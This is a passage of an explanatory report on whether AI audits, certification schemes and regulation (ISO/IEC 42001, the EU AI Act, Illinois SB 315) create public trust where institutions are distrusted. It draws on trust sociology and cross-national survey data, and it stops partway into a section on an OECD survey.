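# Whether Audits and Certification Produce Public Trust in AI Where Institutions Are Distrusted

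## What AI assurance is and what it is meant to do for trust

AI assurance is the set of procedures by which someone other than the user checks an AI system, or the company behind it, and reports the result. Accountants, food inspectors and product testers have used versions of these procedures for decades. They exist because most people cannot check for themselves. A job applicant cannot inspect the program that ranked her application, and the employer who bought the program usually cannot either, so both rely on an expert who has inspected it.

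Governments and companies hope that AI assurance will make the public trust AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the bloc's AI Act, restates the Act's aim of promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". The hope makes sense only if people believe the experts who provide the assurance, which is a lot to assume where most people have little confidence in government, courts or large companies.

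### From a standard to a mark

For software that ranks job applicants, a standard is a document that lists what a careful maker should do. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It deals with management, including who is responsible for an AI system, how the company weighs risks and handles data, and who monitors the system once customers are using it.

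An auditor checks a company against a standard, and if the company passes, a certifier issues a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, one firm normally does both. Workday (2025), a large American seller of finance and human resources software, got its certificate from the audit firm Schellman. It also had Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, assess its AI programme against a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to Coalfire's Mandy Pote, Workday's staff explained the programme's design and provided documents and evidence of their risk practices. This kind of assessment examines how a company runs its AI work, which is different from testing the software by running thousands of job applications through it and counting which applicants it rejects.

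Outsiders can easily miss this difference. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, a report on a maker of biometric entry systems, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs. Certifiers sometimes put such limits in writing. Workday's cloud-privacy certificate does not concern AI, but it also covers a management system. On it, EY CertifyPoint warns readers not to take it as a guarantee of how well the company performs, because the assessors look only at samples.

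Because anyone can issue a certificate, organisations called accreditors examine certification firms and approve them for particular standards. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported one such approval, for the American accounting firm Aprio. Accreditors recognise one another's work through an international association, Global ACI. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which includes only certificates with this backing, counted more than 3.28 million at the end of 2025 across the management standards it covers. About 1.6 million were for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. That edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, so AI certification is a new part of a very large, established industry.

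Someone also has to see the mark, and with ISO/IEC 42001 that is mostly a purchasing department. Lagonsin's report presents the certificate as a possible help with procurement checks in government, healthcare and finance. Workday writes that good AI governance "helps drive trust in our products", but the customers it has in mind are employers. A job applicant whose CV is processed by the software may never hear of the certificate. If she does, she has to believe that the standard requires the right things, that the auditor checked properly, that the certifier would have refused a bad company, and that the accreditor would have noticed if the certifier had not. She is unlikely to know anyone at these bodies. Sociologists call this kind of reliance system trust, meaning trust in an impersonal arrangement and its controls.

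### The schemes at the end of 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and already used on several continents. Snode Technologies' *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) describes an assessment in South Africa by the certifier SanCert, which made Snode, a cyber-defence company in Pretoria, one of the first in the country to hold the certificate. Because the standard is international, the case does not show whether countries with low confidence in their institutions have built their own AI schemes, but it does show that companies can be certified without a national scheme.

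The EU's AI Act will make checks compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk, and a hiring tool is one of them. The legal term for the check is conformity assessment. One might expect an outside inspector, which the Act calls a notified body, to carry it out. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, that depends on what the system does:

- For biometric systems, the maker may choose between checking itself and hiring a notified body, provided it has fully applied the EU's official standards. Otherwise it must hire one.
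- For the other listed uses, the maker checks itself and no notified body takes part. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* places employment and essential services in this group, and credit scoring counts as an essential service.
- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, the procedure in that law applies.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the self-check. The maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process matches the documentation. So for a hiring or credit tool in Europe, the law provides for a standard and a declaration, but no independent auditor, certifier or accreditor between them. The Commission can bring in notified bodies later.

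None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendment delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool already on the market by the December 2027 date is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, but tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, by the time of the update.

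Illinois has set stricter independence rules, for different companies. Its Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and finds no equivalent audit duty in California or New York law. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for handling catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also sets standards for auditors' expertise and freedom from financial conflicts of interest, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law also lets the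 state's emergency management agency publish a list of compliant developers, the closest thing in the law to a mark that the public might see.

In the newest and loosest scheme, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, so the auditors may well start before there are many standards to audit against.

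Of these four schemes, only ISO/IEC 42001 was producing certificates in any number by late 2026. The public has had little AI assurance to react to, so much of the evidence about its effect on them has to come from experiments and from older kinds of certification.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Social scientists usually define trust as the expectation that others will act in ways that benefit us, or at least do not harm us (Justino and Samarin, *Trust in a Changing World*, 2024). Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system or institution deserves reliance, whatever people believe about it.

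Policy documents often conflate trust with trustworthiness. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), an essay on the EU's AI Act, points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust, as if one would follow from the other. "Trustworthy AI" also has no settled meaning. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the confusion to four outlooks. Technocrats treat trust as something to measure. Others treat it as a social contract, a question of who holds power, or something people verify in everyday use. Assurance fits the technocratic outlook best, while people concerned mainly with power will first want to know who appointed the auditor.

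Trust is warranted when it results from trustworthiness and is proportionate to it. An employer who trusts a good hiring tool because its logo looks official is right by luck, and would trust a bad tool with the same logo just as much.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, and people can trust too much or too little. A personnel manager over-trusts hiring software if she takes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that it ranks people fairly and stops reading the applications it rejects. If the software marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history, she will not find out. Borrowers under-trust a bank's credit tool if careful tests have confirmed that it judges borrowers more accurately than the bank's loan officers do, but they assume that all certificates are for sale and borrow from a moneylender at three times the rate. A good assurance scheme would make the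 manager more suspicious and the borrowers less suspicious. A scheme that aims only to raise trust therefore has the wrong aim for the manager.

### How surveys measure confidence in institutions

The borrowers' suspicion of certificates may be part of a wider suspicion of institutions, which surveys have tracked for decades. The most widely used is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked representative national samples the same questions since 1981. Interviewers ask how much confidence people have in their government, parliament and other bodies, and offer four answers: "a great deal", "quite a lot", "not very much" and "none at all". Researchers usually combine the first two and call the result institutional trust.

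Trust in government varies widely between countries, according to Justino and Samarin's analysis of the 2017 to 2022 survey wave. Fewer than 3% of respondents in China, Vietnam, Tajikistan, the Philippines, Singapore and Indonesia had no trust at all in their government, compared with more than half in Peru, Tunisia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Venezuela. Across all countries, the share with no trust at all was almost a quarter, up from just over 16% in 2005.

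In this report, a low-trust society is a country where most people report little confidence in its main public institutions. Such a country need not be poor. In the same survey wave, an average of 50% of respondents in low-income countries trusted their government a great deal or quite a lot, compared with 40% in high-income countries. The average in low-income countries had fallen from 58% in the 2005 to 2009 survey, while the average in high-income countries had hardly changed. If distrust of institutions weakens a certificate, the problem extends beyond Latin America and the Middle East.

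These figures can go out of date. Mexico is among the countries where most people had no trust in the government, yet Justino and Samarin also report that more than half of Mexicans trusted their president a lot in the latest round of a separate survey of the Americas. Part of the gap may come from asking about a person rather than a government, and part from the date. The WVS also has no questions about auditors, certifiers or standards bodies, so anyone who uses it to predict how people will receive an AI certificate is assuming that confidence in the government carries over to these groups.

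High confidence in authoritarian states is even harder to interpret. People there may tell an interviewer what is safe to say, and Justino and Samarin cite several studies in which citizens of non-democracies overstated their support for the regime. They also mention that people may sincerely trust a government about which they hear mostly good news. A government seal on an AI system should reassure people who believe the good news and do little for those who are only being careful, but both groups give the same survey answer. Fear also doesn't explain the whole list, since Indonesia and the Philippines hold competitive elections.

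The WVS has a separate question about trust in other people, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The share choosing trust was much steadier than trust in institutions, at 27% worldwide in 2005 and 24% in 2022. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, trust in other people rose over this period while trust in government fell. This matters for assurance because someone who distrusts every official body may still take the word of a neighbour, a colleague or a local doctor about whether an AI tool is safe to use.

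### Three claims about assurance

The argument that AI assurance produces public trust contains three claims that people often treat as one. One is that assurance raises trust. Researchers test this by comparing people who see a certificate, label or audit report with similar people who do not.

Another claim is that assurance raises trust equally across societies. A positive result from one country cannot establish this, especially if people there already trust the certifier. Testing the claim requires comparing people with high and low confidence in institutions, and allowing for the possibility that a mark from a distrusted body has no effect on trust or lowers it.

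The most demanding claim is that assurance raises warranted trust. Testing it requires measuring both the quality of the certified systems and what people think of them. If a certificate persuaded everyone and went to good and bad hiring tools alike, it would raise trust equally everywhere but leave job applicants worse off.

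## How trust in persons differs from trust in systems

A job applicant whose CV goes through certified software depends on an auditor, a certifier and an accreditor whom she will never meet. If a friend recommended the software instead, she would know from years of friendship how careful he is and whether he exaggerates. He would also have something to lose by misleading her. She has neither assurance with a certification firm in another city. Sociologists have tried since the 1960s to explain why people still rely so often on strangers and organisations, and their explanations help predict when a certificate will fail to reassure anyone.

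### Luhmann on trust and confidence

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust reduces complexity. As Frederiksen explains the theory, many futures are possible but only one will happen, and nobody can think all of them through. Luhmann calls this excess of possibilities complexity, and people experience it as uncertainty. An applicant who trusts an employer ignores the possibility that the job does not exist, that the recruiter will sell her address or that the software will reject her because of her postcode. She has no proof that these things won't happen, but she acts as if they won't, so she can apply for twenty jobs instead of investigating one.

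People can keep an eye on a friend themselves, but they rely on others, such as inspectors, auditors or judges, to monitor a system. Susan Shapiro's *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) quotes Luhmann's remark in *Trust and Power* (English edition 1979) that control over trust "can only be exercised as someone's main occupation", and that everyone else must rely on the specialist. Someone who trusts a system is therefore trusting its controls, usually without knowing much about them.

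Trust in a system also depends on whether other people trust it. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her. Certificates work a little like banknotes. If most purchasing departments ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a manager can ask for it without having any opinion of the auditors. If she learns that nobody takes the certificate seriously, it becomes worthless to her even if the audits are excellent.

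Luhmann (2000, first published in 1988), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, separates confidence from trust, which everyday language does not distinguish. People have confidence when they do not consider an alternative, as when they go for a Sunday walk without worrying that a car will leave the road and hit them. They trust when they could have avoided a risk and took it anyway, for example by hiring a babysitter or buying a used car. If things go wrong, a walker hit by a car blames the driver, while the buyer of a bad car regrets his own decision. Luhmann argues that taking part in large systems such as the economy or politics requires confidence, so his term covers much of what other sociologists call system trust.

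An employer who buys hiring software trusts it in Luhmann's sense, because she could have gone on reading CVs herself. Most applicants can avoid the software only by not applying, so their attitude is closer to what Luhmann calls confidence. According to Luhmann, people who lose trust stop doing whatever required it, while people who lose confidence feel alienated, and some retreat into small local circles, but they may go on taking part. So an employer who stops believing in certificates may stop buying the software, while an applicant who stops believing in them will probably send her CV anyway. Usage figures would therefore overstate public trust.

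Luhmann expected loss of confidence and loss of trust to reinforce each other. His example was wealthy Brazilians who invested in surplus apartment buildings instead of industry, which helped keep the economy too weak to inspire much confidence. But this cycle can break. People with a low opinion of banks or bureaucracies in general often think well of their own bank or doctor, and Luhmann thought such good experiences might protect the wider system.

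### Access points

*The Consequences of Modernity*, by the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990), explains why trust in medicine depends so much on the doctor. Giddens calls money and bodies of expertise such as medicine "abstract systems", and the places where the public meets the people who run them "access points". Passengers know that the safety of a flight depends on engineering and air traffic control, but Giddens thinks the cabin crew's calm cheerfulness probably reassures them as much as any number of safety statistics. Judges and doctors also have a professional manner that reassures people. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, partly because patients would trust a hospital less if they knew about every mistake on its wards.

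Giddens attributes people's trust in abstract systems to schooling and lack of choice as well as to staff. Schools teach science as near-certain results, and pupils come away respecting technical knowledge in general. Above all, people have few alternatives, and Giddens describes most trust in abstract systems as tacit acceptance of that situation. Someone who dislikes fluoride can buy bottled water, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether. Bad experiences at an access point lead some people to leave the system if they can, and others to carry on in what Giddens calls "resigned cynicism".

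AI assurance has almost no access points. A job applicant may meet a recruiter and a borrower may meet a loan officer, but the public rarely meets a certifier's auditors, who visit companies. If Giddens is right, people will judge certifiers by the officials they have met. A government seal on an AI system therefore has an advantage where those officials are mostly courteous, but it may be distrusted where people know the state mainly through traffic police who expect bribes. In such places, a loan officer with a good local reputation might do more for trust in a bank's credit tool than any certificate, although she probably knows no more than her customers about how it works.

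### Three sources of trust

The American sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three sources of trust. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, calls them process-based, characteristics-based and institution-based. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, as when a shop has always given the right change. Characteristics-based trust comes from something the parties share, such as family, religion or home town. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements such as licences, professional qualifications and certificates.

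According to Shapiro, Zucker traced how trust based on past dealings declined in the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as immigrants arrived, people moved around the country, trade crossed longer distances and group boundaries, and firms came and went too quickly to build up a record. Certificates are useful in these conditions. They also suit AI, because a model may be only months old and its maker may be on another continent.

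Sources of trust can also combine. Shapiro retells Max Weber's account of Protestant sects in America, which investigated a candidate's moral worth, put him on probation and held a vote of the members before baptising and admitting him. A certificate of membership then got him credit everywhere, even from strangers outside the sect, because they knew how strict it was. The government had no part in this certificate, so a country where people distrust the state may still have institution-based trust if some other body has a reputation for refusing people. Schilke and colleagues propose that different degrees of uncertainty call for different sources of trust, which is a reason to doubt that a friend's word could replace certificates in every use of AI.

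### Assurance and goodwill

Zucker's scheme doesn't specify what people expect when they trust. Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, distinguish two expectations, assurance and trust. Assurance is the belief that a partner's incentives will make him cooperate. Trust is a bias toward judging a partner favorably on incomplete information. A borrower has assurance if she expects fair treatment because the regulator would otherwise fine the bank, and trust if she expects it because she thinks the staff are decent people.

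On this definition, "AI assurance" is a well-chosen name, because an audit backed by a penalty gives people a reason to expect good conduct from a company whatever its motives. A programme that worked perfectly would make trust in AI companies unnecessary, so asking people whether they trust those companies might be the wrong way for a government to judge it. But people still have to believe that the incentives are real. If they think a company can buy its way out of a penalty, they have no assurance, and if they also know nothing about the company, they are unlikely to trust it either.

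People who distrust institutions usually stay with someone they know. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, 1998) reports an experiment in each country in which uncertainty led people to commit to particular partners. People with little trust in others did so more often than people with a lot. Commitment is safe, but people lose more by it as better offers appear elsewhere, as when a borrower pays a moneylender three times the bank's rate. The Conversation's *Are some cultures less trusting than others* describes research in which Japanese people were more willing than British people to make costly commitments that lowered their financial risk. The article suggests that cultures may differ in the type of trust they show rather than the amount.

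These experiments are about trust in other people, which can rise while trust in government falls. Someone who trusts strangers but not the government might believe a consumer group's certification mark even if she ignores an official one, while someone who distrusts both is more likely to stay with the moneylender.

### What African respondents mean by trust

Most of this theory comes from Europe, the United States and Japan. It can be checked against *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025), which surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. The survey, conducted between July and October 2023, included closed questions and also asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them.

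Many respondents mentioned reliability, consistency or transparency, which an auditor can examine, but often together with goodwill and loyalty. "We trust those who have our best interests at heart", one wrote, and another called trust "a two-way relation". The paper links such answers to the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso's account of African views of trust, in which trusting people requires believing that they mean well and will try, but not being certain of their ability. This is much closer to what Yamagishi calls trust than to assurance. Someone who hears that a company passed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit learns little about whether it has her interests at heart.

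Some of the evidence also fits what Giddens wrote about access points. Amugongo and colleagues cite earlier research in which rural Namibians trusted decisions about technology made by members of their community whom they considered more skilled. In their own survey, 76 of the 111 respondents living in Africa trusted medical AI, compared with 16 of the 46 who had moved away. They suggest that respondents in Africa may have pictured a doctor they had a long-standing connection with, and that those abroad may have heard more about racial discrimination in medicine. The paper reports answers about a local doctor together with those about a national hospital, so the results cannot show how much knowing the doctor mattered.

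The survey is weak evidence about the African public. Nine in ten respondents had a university degree, most had links to two workshops on trust and AI, in Namibia and Ghana, and nearly all answered in English. The researchers did not measure confidence in institutions, so the answers cannot be taken to represent low-trust societies. They also had no comparison group from other continents, and they acknowledge that people elsewhere connect trust with morality too. Still, the answers give reason not to assume that educated people who work with modern technology think of trust only as a belief about controls. If members of the public also see trust as more than that, even an honest and competent certifier might not convince some of them.

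### A regulator that punishes

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply Giddens's ideas to AI. Their starting point is that most people are not users of AI in the way they are users of a phone. Banks, employers and public bodies use AI on them, often without their noticing. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI. Their argument has five premises:

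1. Members of the public cannot judge individual AI systems.
2. They therefore judge AI as a whole, by its rules and by whether anyone enforces them.
3. Expert auditors can tell good systems from bad ones if developers document them in a standard form.
4. An authority has the power to punish the makers of bad systems and uses it according to the rules.
5. The public sees the punishments and infers that the systems still in use deserve trust.

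The documents are for auditors, not the public. They would record facts such as a system's test results and training data, and auditors would build up something like case law about which systems had passed and why. Knowles and Richards argue that explaining to the public how an AI system works could lower trust, because it might imply that people have to judge the system for themselves. They also think that having many companies certify themselves would harm trust. This concern applies to the EU's AI Act, under which the makers of hiring and credit tools will check their own products.

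People cannot rely on an authority to punish wrongdoing if it is weak or corrupt. A weak regulator may have excellent auditors and still be unable to collect a fine from a foreign company. A corrupt one may punish only the firms that have not bribed it. When it bans a lending app, people who know this may ask which competitor wanted the app gone. The ban then gives them no reason to trust the system, even if the app really was dangerous.

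Knowles and Richards write that rules lose legitimacy when nobody punishes those who break them, and that trust is stronger when checks and balances limit those in power. They also think that the US congressional hearings on Facebook exposed how little elected officials understood. They propose a complete and visibly working system of regulation, but do not explain how a government that people already distrust could convince them that it had built one. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether people who see a developer punished come to trust AI more.

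The difficulty is greater when the state uses the AI. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) describes a self-learning program that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and that turned out to be biased against ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. Parents could not take their claims to a different tax authority. In such a case, the regulator would have to punish another part of the same state, and citizens who see the state as a single body will not expect it to.

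Part of the model could still work under a bad regulator. If developers had to publish their documents, or at least open them to outsiders, universities, journalists or foreign auditors could examine them. These groups could not fine anyone, but their findings would not depend on the regulator's honesty.

### Who guards the guardians

Adding another checker raises the old question of who checks the checkers. Shapiro asks "who guards the guardians?" and answers, "Trust does." In Shapiro's account, people lack the expertise, access and time to inspect a company's accounts or test a drug, so they rely on "guardians of trust" such as auditors, inspectors, licensing boards and insurers. They cannot inspect the guardians either, for the same reasons, so each guardian needs a guardian of its own.

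If an applicant distrusts the certifier that issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier's accreditation will reassure her only if she trusts the accreditor.

Shapiro gives reasons for doubt that apply even when nobody takes a bribe. The company under audit usually pays the auditor, and when Shapiro wrote, a single client could provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest bad report could be "corporate suicide". Guardians also compete for clients, which tempts them to lower their standards. Some swindlers seek out inspection, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass is so good for sales. Others invent a guardian, as in the investment frauds Shapiro describes, whose organisers claimed that an insurance company protected investors' money. The company had no assets, the swindlers or their associates often ran it, and its logo closely resembled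 that of the US federal deposit insurer.

In principle, people could keep asking who checks each checker, but in practice they fly, take medicines and keep money in banks, so something stops the regress. Habit may be part of the explanation. On Giddens's account, most people never ask who inspects the aviation inspectors, because they grew up with air travel and it nearly always works. AI certificates cannot rely on habit yet, because nobody has had years of uneventful experience with them. Even people who think every official is corrupt still catch the bus, so habit explains why people use a system better than it explains whether they believe in it.

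Rival checkers could also stop the regress, because each has a reason to expose the others. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, quotes David Hume's maxim that the designer of a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" and design the checks accordingly. This approach suits distrustful people because it does not ask them to think well of anyone, but it works only if the rivals are independent. Shapiro notes that when one of several overlapping guardians fails, the others sometimes make up for it, but one failure can also cause others. Three certifiers that depend on the same ministry for their licences offer little more protection than one. It also matters who pays. Shapiro mentions a bond-rating firm that charged investors instead of the companies it rated, and an AI auditor working for consumers or trade unions would have similar reasons to be strict.

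Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that reputation keeps institutions honest because the community they serve watches them and thinks less of them when they cheat, so "the guarded guard the guardians". This is plausible for rules against harvesting out of season, one of the essay's examples, because neighbours can see who breaks them. It is harder to apply to an auditor who skipped half the tests on a credit model. For reputation to work there, the public would need a free press or a whistleblower to find out, and the auditor would need to lose business as a result.

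Visible punishment, which Knowles and Richards rely on, can stop the regress where people trust the courts or the regulator. Where they don't, a punishment might still persuade them if it clearly hurt the people in charge. For example, a regulator that fined a company owned by the president's brother would be hard to accuse of favouritism. The fine would be convincing because few distrusted regulators are likely to impose one. But Möllering (2005) argues in *Understanding trust from the perspective* that institutions on which people base their trust become objects of trust themselves, and that trust always involves a leap of faith.

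### What to expect where institutions are distrusted

If a national agency certifies a hiring tool, the theory does not give the same prediction for every low-trust society, because people can distrust the agency for different reasons.

How much the agency's mark should change an applicant's trust in a tool depends on how much more often she thinks good tools get the mark than bad ones. If she thinks the agency is idle and signs whatever companies send it, the mark should have no effect. The same is true if she thinks the agency sells its approval and every company pays. But if she thinks honest companies refuse to pay, or that only the government's friends get the mark, she has reason to trust the tool less than if it had no mark. If she suspects the agency is slack but thinks it would catch the worst products, the mark should raise her trust somewhat, though less than it would if she had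 full faith in the agency.

A country contains all of these people, so certification will most likely have a weaker average effect in a low-trust society than elsewhere. But an average near zero could mean that nobody cares about the mark, or that it reassures some people and alarms others. Researchers can tell which only if they ask what people think of the particular certifier. General questions about confidence in government are a poor substitute, as Weber's sects show.

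Luhmann's distinction also implies that attitudes and behaviour may not change together. If a certification mark makes applicants trust hiring software less, most will still apply for jobs, so a study that measured only use could miss the loss of trust.

The theory would be in doubt if a certification mark raised trust as much among people who thought the certifier corrupt as among people who thought it honest. That would suggest that people respond to an official-looking logo rather than to what they believe about the controls behind it, as the victims of the swindlers Shapiro describes did when the insurer was an empty company.

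## What surveys show about institutional trust and attitudes to AI

Surveys do not show that AI is least popular in countries where most people distrust the institutions that are supposed to control it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) found that Romanians trust AI about as much as Danes do, although only a quarter of Romanians trust their parliament, compared with two-thirds of Danes. Within countries, however, people who trust institutions tend to think better of AI than people who don't.

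Most of the evidence comes from three large international surveys. One included a question about whether assurance would make people more willing to trust AI, but none measured the effect of showing people a certificate. They can show how much distrust of AI there is for assurance to overcome, and whether distrust of institutions is a likely cause.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The survey covering the most countries is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, by a University of Melbourne team (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The team surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They recruited about a thousand people in each country from a research company's panels.

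The team randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI such as chatbots, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps employers choose and promote staff, or AI systems in general. It then asked how willing people were to rely on the system's output, share information with it and trust it, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

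Overall, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat willing to trust AI. The share was lowest in Finland (25%) and Japan (28%), and highest in India (76%) and Nigeria (79%). Willingness was highest for medical AI (52%) and lowest for AI used in hiring and promotion (42%). The country percentages make countries look further apart than their average answers do, because they count everyone who is even "somewhat willing". The average answer was mildly unwilling in Finland (3.2) and mildly willing in Nigeria (5.3), on a scale where 4 means neither willing nor unwilling and 5 means somewhat willing.

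The accounting firm KPMG helped pay for the research. It sells assurance, so it gains if people conclude that the public wants more safeguards around AI. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team worked independently, and KPMG has no obvious reason to want Nigeria rather than Finland to come top. The firm's interest matters more for the part of the study that tries to explain trust, because there the researchers had to decide which questions to group together and what to call each group.

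### What predicts trust in the Melbourne survey

To explain trust, Gillespie and colleagues used a structural equation model, a statistical technique that combines answers to related questions into a few factors and estimates how strongly each factor predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. They compared four:

| Factor | What it combines | Link with trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe; confidence in the bodies that develop and use it | .62 |
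| Benefits | Expecting AI to bring a range of benefits | .23 |
| Knowledge | Training in AI, knowledge of it and confidence in using it | .11 |
| Risks | Concern about a range of possible harms | −.08 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. By the model's estimate, a person one standard deviation above average on the institutional factor will be .62 standard deviations above average in trust. Together the factors account for 79% of the variation in trust, which is high for an opinion survey.

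The factor behind the .62 measures confidence in how people govern and use AI, which is different from institutional trust as the World Values Survey measures it. The .62 therefore doesn't prove that trust in AI depends on trust in institutions. The questions cover whether present law is enough to make AI safe, and whether governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and health services will use AI in the public's best interests. Someone in Buenos Aires who despises her congress would still get a respectable score if she expected hospitals and universities to use AI well, and a Finn with complete faith in the courts would get a low one if he thought the law had not caught up with chatbots.

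The institutional factor also overlaps with the outcome it predicts, which combines willingness to trust AI with the belief that AI is accurate, safe and ethically sound. A respondent who agrees that the law makes AI safe has already largely agreed that AI is safe. Answering both sets of questions in one sitting probably strengthens the link further, since some people agree with almost any statement. A high number is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that better laws or more audits would raise trust. Gillespie and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from the data.

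In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43% by the end of 2024, but people's average rating of whether laws and safeguards were adequate had not changed. A loss of faith in the law therefore cannot explain the fall in trust. The researchers suspect that people had used AI more and seen its mistakes.

The model also pools respondents from all 47 countries, so the .62 mixes differences between countries with differences between people in the same country. Indian and Finnish respondents, for example, differ in far more than their opinions of regulators. To find the effect of institutional trust, researchers need to compare people who live under the same institutions and ask them about those institutions directly.

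### Whether AI is good for humanity

The latest round of the World Values Survey, Wave 8, includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity alongside the usual ones about confidence in institutions, so the two attitudes can be compared. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% called AI good. About 12% of the whole sample said they had never heard of AI.

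This question measures how people feel about AI as a historical development, and only indirectly whether they would trust a particular system enough to rely on it. Someone may think AI is good for humanity because it will help find new medicines, and still not want it to sort their job application. People who use a chatbot every day may also worry about what the technology will do to the world their children grow up in.

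The best predictor of whether people think AI is good or bad is whether they think science and technology make the world better or worse, which has little to do with institutions. Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model on the answers to 287 other survey questions and tested it on respondents it had not seen. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time. Without the science question, the figure fell to about 75%. The drop was small because other answers contain some of the same information, but no other single question contributed nearly as much. In separate models for each country, the science question was among the ten most useful in at least half of the test runs in 20 of the 24 samples. The next most frequent question reached that level in five samples.

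Institutions still matter to attitudes to AI. Flanders and Nungsari combined 43 questions, about subjects such as confidence in public bodies, corruption and the fairness of elections, into a measure they call institutional legitimacy. They then compared each respondent's score with the average for her own country, so a Peruvian counts as trusting if she scores above the Peruvian average.

They also sorted the countries into three groups with similar values. One group contains Peru, Colombia, Nigeria, Bolivia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. In this group, people who saw their institutions as more legitimate were more likely to think AI good for humanity, even after the researchers accounted for their views on science, resources, religious outlook and several other attitudes. The same was true in a group containing Sweden, Japan and the United States, and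 the researchers found no significant difference in the strength of the link between the two groups.

This is the best evidence here that in countries where confidence is low, such as Peru, people who trust institutions more also tend to approve of AI more. But the result is an average over ten quite different countries, so the link could be strong in Malaysia and weak in Peru.

Another of the study's findings seems to point the opposite way. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The profile most favourable to AI, in which 62% called it good, consists of secular people who are liberal about private life and have relatively weak confidence in institutions and the media. This is consistent with the substitution pathway, in which people favour AI because they distrust the human institutions it might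 replace.

Within this profile, members with more confidence in institutions liked AI more, the opposite of what one would expect if distrust attracted people to AI. The profile's members also differ from other people in religion and in their views on family life, so something other than distrust may explain why they ranked highest. They led only narrowly over a profile of religious people who are well integrated into institutions, which came in at 61%. About a fifth of the distrustful profile's members are from Canada, more than from any other country, so the profile is a poor guide to opinion in Lima or Lagos. Which of the eleven profiles a person belongs to explains less than 1% of the variation in opinions about AI.

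### Trusting people and trusting countries

The third survey is about governments' use of AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) presents results from a 2025 survey in its member countries, most of which are wealthy. Respondents rated how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes: better-tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human control of important decisions, openness about where the government uses AI, and fair treatment.

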